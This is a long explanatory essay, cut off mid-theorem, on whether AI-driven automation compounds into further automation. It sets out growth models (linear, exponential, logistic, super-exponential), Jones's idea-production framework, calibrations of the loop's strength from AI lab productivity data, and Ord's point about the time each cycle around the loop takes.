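# Does AI-driven automation compound? Feedback from automation into further automation

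## Automation capacity, adoption and the shapes of growth

AI-driven automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that people would otherwise do, such as writing software, answering customers or running experiments. Companies that build AI systems use them to write the code that trains the next systems, and spend the revenue from them on more computer chips, so automation helps produce more automation. Economists and AI researchers disagree about where this leads. The amount of automated work could grow by a constant percentage each year, grow by a percentage that keeps rising, or grow fast for a few years and then level off.

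Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. People use "automation" for both how much work machines do and how widely firms use them, and "exponential" for almost any fast growth.

### Capacity and share

Automation capacity is the amount of work machines can do in a given time. The unit can be lines of code per day, parcels per hour, or the hours skilled people would need for the same job. Capacity has no fixed upper limit, whereas automation share, the fraction of tasks or firms that use automation, cannot exceed 100%.

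Suppose a software firm's staff write 50,000 lines of code a month by hand while machines write another 50,000, so the automated share is 50%. A year later machines write all 100,000 lines, and the share reaches 100%. The share cannot rise further, but machine output can keep growing, to 200,000 lines a month the next year and 400,000 the year after. Anyone who plotted only the share would see the curve go flat and might well conclude that automation at the firm had stopped growing. The share can also overstate growth in automation. If the firm had instead dismissed its programmers and kept only the 50,000 lines that machines already wrote, the share would have jumped from 50% to 100% with no increase in machine output.

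Figures for both the share and the volume of code written by AI are available for at least one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As a rough estimate, if Claude's share rose from 4% in 2024 to 80% in the second quarter of 2026, its daily output per engineer rose from 0.04 to 6.4 times an engineer's total daily output in 2024. The share would then have risen 20-fold and the volume 160-fold. The share can grow by at most another quarter, to 100%, whereas volume has no upper limit by definition.

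These figures measure capacity only indirectly. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Engineers also still direct and review what Claude writes, so people do some of the work behind machine-written lines. Favaro and Clark add a figure from outside the company. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. That count includes changes people made by hand.

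Automation capacity depends on how many copies of an AI system can run at once and what each copy can do. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts growth in the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run at more than a factor of three per year over five years. On that trend, capacity would grow even if nobody bought more chips and no more firms adopted AI.

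Scores on tests of AI ability, like shares, cannot exceed 100%, so they can rise little further once they are near that limit, even if the systems keep improving. According to Anthropic, the success rate on CORE-Bench, which asks an AI system to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near its maximum fifteen months later.

### One pass around the loop

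In a feedback loop, a system's output today becomes an input to its output tomorrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use nearly this definition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that arguably most technologies have such effects.

For AI, one pass might start with an engineer at a laboratory asking a model that can write and run code to speed up the program that trains new models. The model rewrites part of the code, runs it, times it and tries again until the program runs twice as fast. The laboratory's chips can now do two months' worth of training in one month, so the next model is better than it otherwise would have been. Engineers give this model larger parts of the next training program to work on, which its predecessor could not have managed, and the model after that benefits in turn. Most of the argument about compounding is about whether each gain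 is larger or smaller than the one before.

The first step of that pass already happens on a small scale. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Favaro and Clark warn against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run. The test indicates how well Claude can optimise training code, but it doesn't measure the other half of the loop, which is how much better the next Claude becomes as a result.

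People are still involved at several points in the loop. At Anthropic, they choose the problems, decide which results to trust and review the code. Their part has shrunk in stages. Until 2023 they wrote everything themselves; then they copied short snippets from chatbots; from 2025 AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) edited whole files; and agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a fully closed loop, "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", according to the company, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Feedback can occur while people are still in the loop, provided that better output from one pass leads to better output from the next.

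Output can return as input by three routes, all of which 80,000 Hours describes:

- Better software: AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, so that the same chips run more AI systems, and abler ones.
- More money for chips: AI systems earn revenue, their owners spend it on computing power, and the added computing power runs and trains systems that earn more.
- Machines that build machines: robots under AI control build the factories, solar panels and chip plants that turn out more robots.

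An outside input is anything that contributes to growth but doesn't come from the loop. If investors pay a laboratory to hire a thousand researchers because interest rates are low, the laboratory's progress may speed up, but its earlier progress didn't cause the hiring. Enough outside money can also produce steep growth, so a steep curve alone doesn't show that there is a loop.

### Four shapes of growth

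Write A for automation capacity, A₀ for its starting value and t for the number of years since the start.

Linear growth adds the same amount, k, every year, so A = A₀ + kt. The percentage growth rate keeps falling because k is a shrinking share of the total.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year: A = A₀(1 + g)ᵗ, where g is the yearly growth rate. Each doubling takes the same amount of time. At 50% a year, capacity doubles about every 1.7 years, whether it is going from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1% a year.

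Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, but its percentage rate falls in proportion to the share of a ceiling already reached, and growth levels off. The addition in any year is r × A × (1 − A/K), where A is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the percentage growth rate without a ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. The yearly addition is largest when A is half of K, and it shrinks toward zero as A approaches K. The curve looks like a stretched S, so it is commonly called an "S-curve".

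In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. A simple model sets the yearly addition to capacity A at c × Aᵖ, with c constant and p greater than 1, so a larger capacity grows by a larger percentage as well as a larger amount.

The table shows three of these curves, each starting at 100 units and adding 50 in the first year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000 units, so this growth requires an r of about 0.556.

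| Year | Linear (plus 50 a year) | Exponential (plus 50% a year) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 225 | 221 |
| 3 | 250 | 338 | 316 |
| 4 | 300 | 506 | 437 |
| 5 | 350 | 759 | 573 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,139 | 709 |
| 7 | 450 | 1,709 | 824 |
| 8 | 500 | 2,563 | 904 |
| 9 | 550 | 3,844 | 952 |
| 10 | 600 | 5,767 | 978 |

The exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 2% after two years, too little for any real measurement of automated work to detect, but by a factor of almost six after ten years. The logistic curve adds the most in the fifth year, 137 units, and only 25 in the tenth. The linear curve stays well below it for the whole decade but keeps rising, and in year 18 it reaches 1,000 units, the limit that the logistic curve approaches but never reaches.

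If growth were super-exponential, with capacity rising by 50% in the first year, 55% in the second, 60% in the third and so on, it would reach about 22,500 units after ten years, nearly four times the exponential figure. Super-exponential growth can also be much faster than this. With p = 2 and a starting rate of 50% a year, the formula c × Aᵖ, applied continuously, reaches infinity after exactly two years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this behaviour, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. No physical quantity can become infinite, so in any real case the formula must fail at some point before the date it gives. A period of super-exponential growth could end after a month or last for decades.

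Over its long history, the world economy has grown roughly super-exponentially, meaning that its growth rate has itself risen. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that output hardly grew before farming, grew by perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and has grown by more than 1% a year since the industrial revolution. Over the last hundred years the rate has been steady, so recent growth has been exponential.

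An automation share must level off because it cannot exceed 100%. The ceiling on capacity, if there is one within reach, would have to come from an external limit, such as too little electricity, too few chips, or work that machines cannot do. Drawing a logistic curve for capacity therefore requires evidence, as does leaving the ceiling out. 80,000 Hours gives electric light as an example of the ordinary case. Once every building had it, people did not keep buying more and more lamps in a self-sustaining cycle. Favaro and Clark concede that the exponential curves in their essay may turn out to be S-curves, but write that they have not yet seen one bend.

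### Good's "unquestionably"

The idea that machines could compound by designing machines is about as old as the field of AI. Its classic statement is the 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He argued that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to the collection of his remarks at organism.earth. That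 did not happen, but the missed date is not evidence against the mechanism he described.

Good's argument has a gap. By definition, the machine could design a better machine, but whether an explosion follows depends on how much better each new machine is. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better than itself, the third manages 2.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

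Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have questioned Good's "unquestionably". He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis" and called it the key issue. The thesis is that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can design. Cunningham and colleagues use economic models to raise the same objection. They argue that even full automation of AI research may not cause an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if some input that AI cannot replace holds up the loop.

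### Feedback without exponential growth

Feedback is so common that finding it proves little. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in a series of blog posts in November 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He observed that tools help to improve other tools, and that these chains of help often form cycles, which contribute to ordinary growth. Occasionally, conditions suit mutual improvement among a set of tools especially well and the whole set gets better quickly, but these bursts "usually run out quickly". Hanson counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

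Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he then led a skilled team that followed this plan for years. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

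Yudkowsky, replying to the posts, argued that Engelbart failed because his work had too little "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. An AI that is better at AI research might make its inventor much better at inventing, whereas a better mouse does not. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but in making it Yudkowsky more or less concedes the general point, because the result then depends on how strong and how fast the feedback loop is.

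A nuclear reactor shows more clearly than any tool that the same kind of feedback can either level off or grow exponentially. Yudkowsky uses the example of the uranium pile that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron gives rise. As the team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose each time and then settled at a new steady value, because k was still below 1. Fermi then ordered the rod out by another twelve inches, which brought k to 1.0006. The neutron level now doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings had multiplied it by about 16,000. Yudkowsky adds that he does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, which need not behave like uranium.

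The claims that AI feeds back into AI and that AI grows exponentially therefore need separate support. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, with all outside inputs held constant, a weak feedback loop makes the percentage growth rate fall, a strong one makes it rise, and growth is exactly exponential only at the threshold between them. Feedback can also be present during steady exponential growth without being what sustains it. Across industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past progress has helped produce new progress, but too weakly to sustain the growth rate by itself, and firms have needed ever more research effort to keep the rate steady.

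The most popular name for the AI loop, "recursive self-improvement", blurs these distinctions. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared how people use the phrase. Some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, and Favaro and Clark require that the process run without people. Two people can therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is already under way or years off. The METR researchers, who also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, stopped using the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

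## The condition for compounding

For a feedback loop with no outside inputs, a single number decides which shape growth takes. It is the exponent p in the previous section's formula for super-exponential growth, which can now take any value:

rate of change of A = c × Aᵖ

As before, A is automation capacity and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how strongly existing capacity speeds up the creation of more. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × Aᵖ⁻¹. As capacity grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays at c if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1.

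The table shows capacity as a multiple of its starting size for five loops that initially grow at 50% a year. Growth compounds continuously, so a steady 50% rate multiplies capacity by about 1.65 in a year, not 1.5.

| Exponent p | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Growth rate at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 14% a year |
| 0.9 | 9 | 58 | 269 | 33% a year |
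| 1 | 12 | 148 | 1,808 | 50% a year |
| 1.1 | 18 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 100% a year |
| 1.5 | infinite in year 4 | – | – | – |

Even the weakest of these loops multiplies capacity twelvefold in ten years, and it never reaches a ceiling. Feedback that is too weak to compound therefore produces continued growth rather than a logistic curve, but each doubling takes longer than the last, by 41% at p = 0.5 and 7% at p = 0.9. At p = 1.1 each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such infinite growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and treats the time taken by each trip around the loop as pivotal.

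### Exponential growth as a knife-edge

Cunningham and colleagues call p = 1 a knife-edge. Compared with a loop at p = 1, a loop at 0.9 is only two-fifths the size after ten years, and a loop at 1.1 is seven times as large. Nobody has found a reason why p should equal 1 in a real loop and stay there.

Growth can still look exponential for a while when p is close to 1 but not equal to it. At p = 0.99, capacity after ten years would be 131 times its starting level, compared with 148 times at p = 1, and hardly any measure of automated work is precise enough to show the difference. A decade of steady growth could therefore come from a loop whose p happens to be close to 1. This explanation is much less convincing when growth has stayed steady for a century, or when many unrelated industries grow steadily. Economists usually explain those cases by something outside the loop that is growing exponentially,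 most often the number of people doing research.

### Research with two drags

The standard version of that explanation is a model that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

growth rate of A = θ × A⁻ᵝ × Iᵞ

In this model A is the level of technology, I is research effort (for example, the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The exponents β and γ stand for two drags on research. (Erdil and his co-authors write λ where this formula has γ.)

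The exponent γ captures duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, because some of the newcomers duplicate experiments already under way or wait for the same results as others. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the growth rate that a given staff can achieve halves each time the technology doubles. Economists have estimated both exponents many times. According to Erdil and colleagues, one pooled analysis of these studies found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and another found weaker diminishing returns to building on a larger stock of ideas.

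With a fixed number of researchers, Jones's model is the same power-law equation, with p = 1 − β. If ideas get any harder to find, p is below 1 and the growth rate falls. A fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth only if β is exactly 0. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model assumes this knife-edge case.

If the number of researchers grows exponentially, however, the knife-edge disappears. Suppose technology temporarily grows faster than usual. Ideas then get harder to find faster than usual too, which pulls growth back down. If technology grows too slowly, the expanding staff catches up with the difficulty and growth recovers. The rate settles where the two forces balance:

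growth rate of A = (γ/β) × growth rate of I

The ratio γ/β is the return to research, usually written r in the literature. If γ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5, and a research staff that grows by 4% a year makes technology grow by 2% a year indefinitely. This exponential growth depends on the staff continuing to grow. If hiring stops, the fixed staff adds the same absolute amount of technology each year, because β is 1, and growth becomes linear. Technology then takes 50 years to double, by which time its growth rate has dropped to 1%.

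The United States seems to have followed roughly this pattern. The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly thirtyfold in total. Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41% a year, to about two and a half times its 1948 level. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a return of 0.27, close to the paper's estimate of 0.32.

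AI fits the pattern too. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability, roughly triples each year. If the return to research is 1, tripling research inputs each year would triple algorithmic efficiency each year, even if no AI system had ever helped with the research. AI revenue funds some of these inputs, which is itself a feedback loop, but outside investors still finance most of the laboratories' spending. The exponential trend in AI software is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI is improving AI.

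### If machines did all the research

The same model shows what would change if machines took over the research. Imagine a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort I rises in step with A. Putting A in place of I in Jones's formula gives:

growth rate of A = θ × Aᵞ⁻ᵝ

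This is the power-law equation again, with p = 1 + γ − β. The growth rate rises if γ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, which means the extra researchers more than offset the extra difficulty.

The loop can therefore accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find (a positive β), as long as γ is larger than β. Noah Smith's 2026 blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that this makes an explosion less likely. It does make one less likely, but the outcome also depends on γ. With γ at 0.5, a β of 0.4 gives the loop with p = 1.1 from the table, and a β of 0.6 gives the loop with p = 0.9.

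Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that r is probably above 1 for AI software. They compare the speed of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers needed to sustain it, and find that software probably improved faster. They conclude that once AI can do all of AI research, it could produce far more advanced systems within months on a fixed stock of chips. They see two main obstacles, limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new system, but think both have plausible workarounds.

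Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI had estimated r for five kinds of software the year before. The table also gives their figure for the US economy, which they re-estimated using data from Bloom and his co-authors.

| Field | Return to research (r) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
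| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming (a family of optimisation problems) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, assuming γ is above 0 |

The ranges in the first four rows are 90% intervals, and only the SAT solver interval is entirely above 1. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the two fields closest to modern AI, the central estimates suggest acceleration, but the intervals are consistent with either outcome.

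The top four estimates are also weaker than they look. For each of these fields, Erdil and his co-authors had only one observation of output, the average speed of progress over four to 21 years. They combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions about γ and β and worked out which values remained plausible. They measured effort by counting the people in a database who had written papers on the subject. They note that a different count would change the results, and that with so little data nobody can check whether the model fits.

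Measuring research effort by counting authors probably biases estimates of r upward. Computer vision software improved because more people worked on it and because they had far more computing power for experiments. Counting only the people attributes to them progress that the computing power made possible, so it overstates the return to research effort as a whole. The same bias would affect any estimate that measures effort by the number of researchers, including Eth and Davidson's. It is the main reason to treat their "probably above 1" as closer to even odds.

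The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program with detailed public records of its playing strength and its developers' tests. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests per day grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4, well above 1, but this shortcut works only once growth has settled at its long-run rate. When Erdil and his co-authors fitted the full model to 255 observations, they got r = 0.83. On that estimate, increasing testing by 23% a year would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, and the observed 55% could not last. However, the estimate is not statistically significantly below 1.

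An r of 0.83 falls short of compounding, but how quickly progress slows depends on the gap between the two exponents, which is small in chess (γ is 0.39 and β is 0.48). If this research were fully automated, p would be about 0.92 and each doubling would take only 6% longer than the one before, so users might not notice the slowdown for years.

The US figure has a different problem. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data carry about as much information about the separate drags as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The data alone therefore don't establish the low US estimate, though people who are confident on other grounds that research drives productivity can still use it.

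### The condition when people and AI work together

No laboratory has automated all of its research, so the condition r > 1 describes a possible future. The baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues covers the present case, in which people and AI systems work together. The model uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed.

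In the model, algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training determine how capable AI systems are. Human researchers, AI capability and the existing level of efficiency then determine how fast efficiency improves. Efficiency therefore affects its own future improvement in two ways. In the self-feedback, today's algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better algorithms make more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. The strength of the core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if:

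self-feedback + (response of progress to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The left side is the loop strength, which plays the same role as p in the power-law equation. The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is new progress divided by the existing level. If the level rises by 1% and new progress rises by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up.

Suppose the self-feedback is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up progress by 0.5%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Because the total is below 1, growth slows if outside inputs stay fixed. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that a 1% gain in capability sped up progress by 0.9%, the total would be 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12 and growth would accelerate, even if people still did much of the work. The elasticities can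 also change as the system grows, so a total above 1 may later fall below it, for instance if a scarce input limits progress.

Studies of software and AI find that the self-feedback is below 1 by itself, as it is in other industries, so acceleration depends on the core loop. To calibrate that loop, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, AI systems and computing power for experiments combine into a single quantity, research effort. They can then rewrite the condition as three factors:

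return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is again Jones's ratio r. In a fully automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. In a laboratory where AI only assists, the product of those two factors may be less than 1, and r then has to be correspondingly larger. Eth and Davidson can therefore expect acceleration after full automation without contradicting Cunningham and his co-authors, who find no acceleration at present.

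### Fifteen per cent a point

The calibration estimates the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, the same shortcut that failed for chess. It sets both rates at a tripling each year, so the return is 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per AI model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Across models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more ECI points, an elasticity of capability of about 6.5 on the paper's scale. One more point therefore takes about 15% more compute. The paper assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, so an efficiency gain of about 15% also adds one point.

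If a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds one ECI point, and that point adds 15% to research effort, then effort grows as fast as efficiency. With a return of 1, that is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of ideas. Growth therefore accelerates by itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15).

A survey of Anthropic staff suggests that each point raises productivity by about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with the coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, the staff surveyed said Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold uplift is 9% a point, because 1.09^16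 is about 4. A rate of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold uplift. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires.

Of these inputs, only the 6.5 comes from a regression over many models, and even that is based on training compute. Some researchers have found that algorithms improved much more at large scale than at small scale. If so, compute and algorithms aren't interchangeable, and the true figure for algorithms could be different.

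The return of 1 is partly a guess. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, so the growth of research effort is uncertain too. The estimate of algorithmic progress also dates from 2024, before AI agents did much of the coding.

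The 9% is the least reliable number. It comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The survey was about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8. The survey also measured help with people's tasks, but research effort includes experiments too, and these don't automatically become cheaper or faster when staff are more productive.

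The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The loop product is the three factors multiplied together, with the capability response held at 6.5.

| Assumption | Added research effort per ECI point | Loop product | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, as in the paper | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Twofold uplift | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.4-fold uplift | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
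| Fourfold uplift that affects one-third of research inputs | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Fourfold uplift, with algorithms improving tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 | already above 1 |

The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range METR found in its early 2026 survey of technical workers. The one-third comes from Epoch AI's estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing AI models. In the last row, changing a single input to another published estimate reverses the conclusion. That row also uses the generous fourfold uplift, so it's probably not the best guess, but the calibration can't rule it out.

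An average over 16 points can also hide a rise in the effect of each point. If Claude raised research effort by only 20% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of the later points would have added about 16%, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the response is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

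### Naam's larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gave a more sceptical estimate in a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog. He expects AI to keep improving very rapidly, but thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the calibration above, it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

His range can be checked if it is put in the terms of that calibration. A loop that must become five to ten times stronger has a product of 0.1 to 0.2. With the same return of 1 and capability response of 6.5, each ECI point would add 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over the 16 points since February 2025, AI would have multiplied total research effort by 1.3 to 1.6, rather than by four.

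That number is believable, because the table shows two ordinary changes to the inputs that lead to it. A 1.4-fold uplift, the low end of METR's survey, is enough to reach Naam's range, with a gap of 7.3. If people count as only a third of research inputs, the gap is 5.3 even with the full fourfold uplift, and more than ten with a twofold uplift.

Another estimate does not rely on surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, a 10% share would mean that one ECI point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The loop would then have to be about five to ten times stronger to compound, the same range as Naam's. The 10% is an illustration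 because no laboratory has published its actual share.

The two estimates therefore differ mostly over how much AI has added to research as a whole, and Naam's range seems more accurate. A fourfold gain in total effort would require that staff judged their own productivity correctly and that experiments sped up as much as coding did, and neither is likely. But his range is no better for predicting the next few ECI points, because it describes average AI assistance over a period when that assistance was changing quickly.

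"Five times stronger" can also refer to either the core loop or the total feedback. Suppose the self-feedback is 0.5 and the core loop adds 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Compounding requires a total of 1, so the core loop has to become five times stronger, rising to 0.5, while the total has to rise only by a factor of about 1.7. Such multiples are comparable only if they describe the same quantity.

Naam supports his scepticism with records of real research work at OpenAI. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, both in July 2026 and over the first seven months of the year. Based on ECI scores and a rule of thumb that links them to METR's coding tests, Naam would have expected 80% success on tasks of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.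 He correctly calculates that these are 16 and 44 times as long as 15 minutes, but acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not the same.

These records are good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about loop strength, which depends on how much research speeds up when models improve, because a model that needs correcting once in seven short tasks can still save a researcher hours. The July records are more relevant because they resembled those from the rest of the year even though new models had come out in the meantime. This suggests that better models added little independence, but researchers who trust a model more may also give it harder tasks of the same length, which could hide an improvement.

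The share of spending that goes to running AI systems may now be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not give the starting level. Estimates of the value of one ECI point range from 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, running AI systems would have to take up about half of all research spending before the loop reached 1, and at 15% even the entire budget would fall just short.

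## The time one cycle takes

Loop strength measures how much of a gain feeds back into further automation, but not how soon. When an AI system finds a better training method, the gain does not feed back until engineers have used the method to train a successor, tested that successor, and put it to work on research. If capacity rises by half on each pass around the loop, then over five years it would grow about 3,300-fold in a laboratory that needs three months per pass, but less than eightfold in one that needs a year, even though the two loops are equally strong.

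In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this duration the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. For a human population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born. Ord thinks researchers have neglected it because they usually describe AI feedback with equations like the power-law equation above, in which every gain immediately starts producing further gains.

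### Growth in steps

Ord counts passes around the loop instead:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here Aₙ is the level reached after n passes, and f(Aₙ) is the amount the next pass adds. If every pass takes the same time T and multiplies A by the same factor m, A grows exponentially, reaching A₀ × m^(t/T) after t years. If m increases as A grows, growth is super-exponential.

The table compares three loops that start at 1 with an initial growth rate of 50% a year. The first two take exactly a year per pass. The second and third both follow the formula 0.5 × A², the second in yearly steps and the third continuously.

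| Year | Constant factor of 1.5 | Growing factor, yearly passes | Growing factor, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | infinite |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.1 | – |
| 4 | 5.1 | 24 | – |
| 5 | 7.6 | 324 | – |
| 6 | 11 | about 53,000 | – |
| 7 | 17 | about 1.4 billion | – |

With yearly passes, A is finite in every year whatever the choice of f, because only a finite number of passes can have happened by a given date and each has added a finite amount. In the power-law equation, by contrast, all super-exponential growth reaches infinity at some date. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without an infinity as the default for AI feedback. The difference is not very comforting, since a billionfold increase in seven years would be as hard to cope with as an infinite one.

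### Ord's theorem

To reach infinity by a fixed date, a loop must complete infinitely many passes before then, so the passes must keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth pass and ΔAₙ the amount it adds. Then A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time
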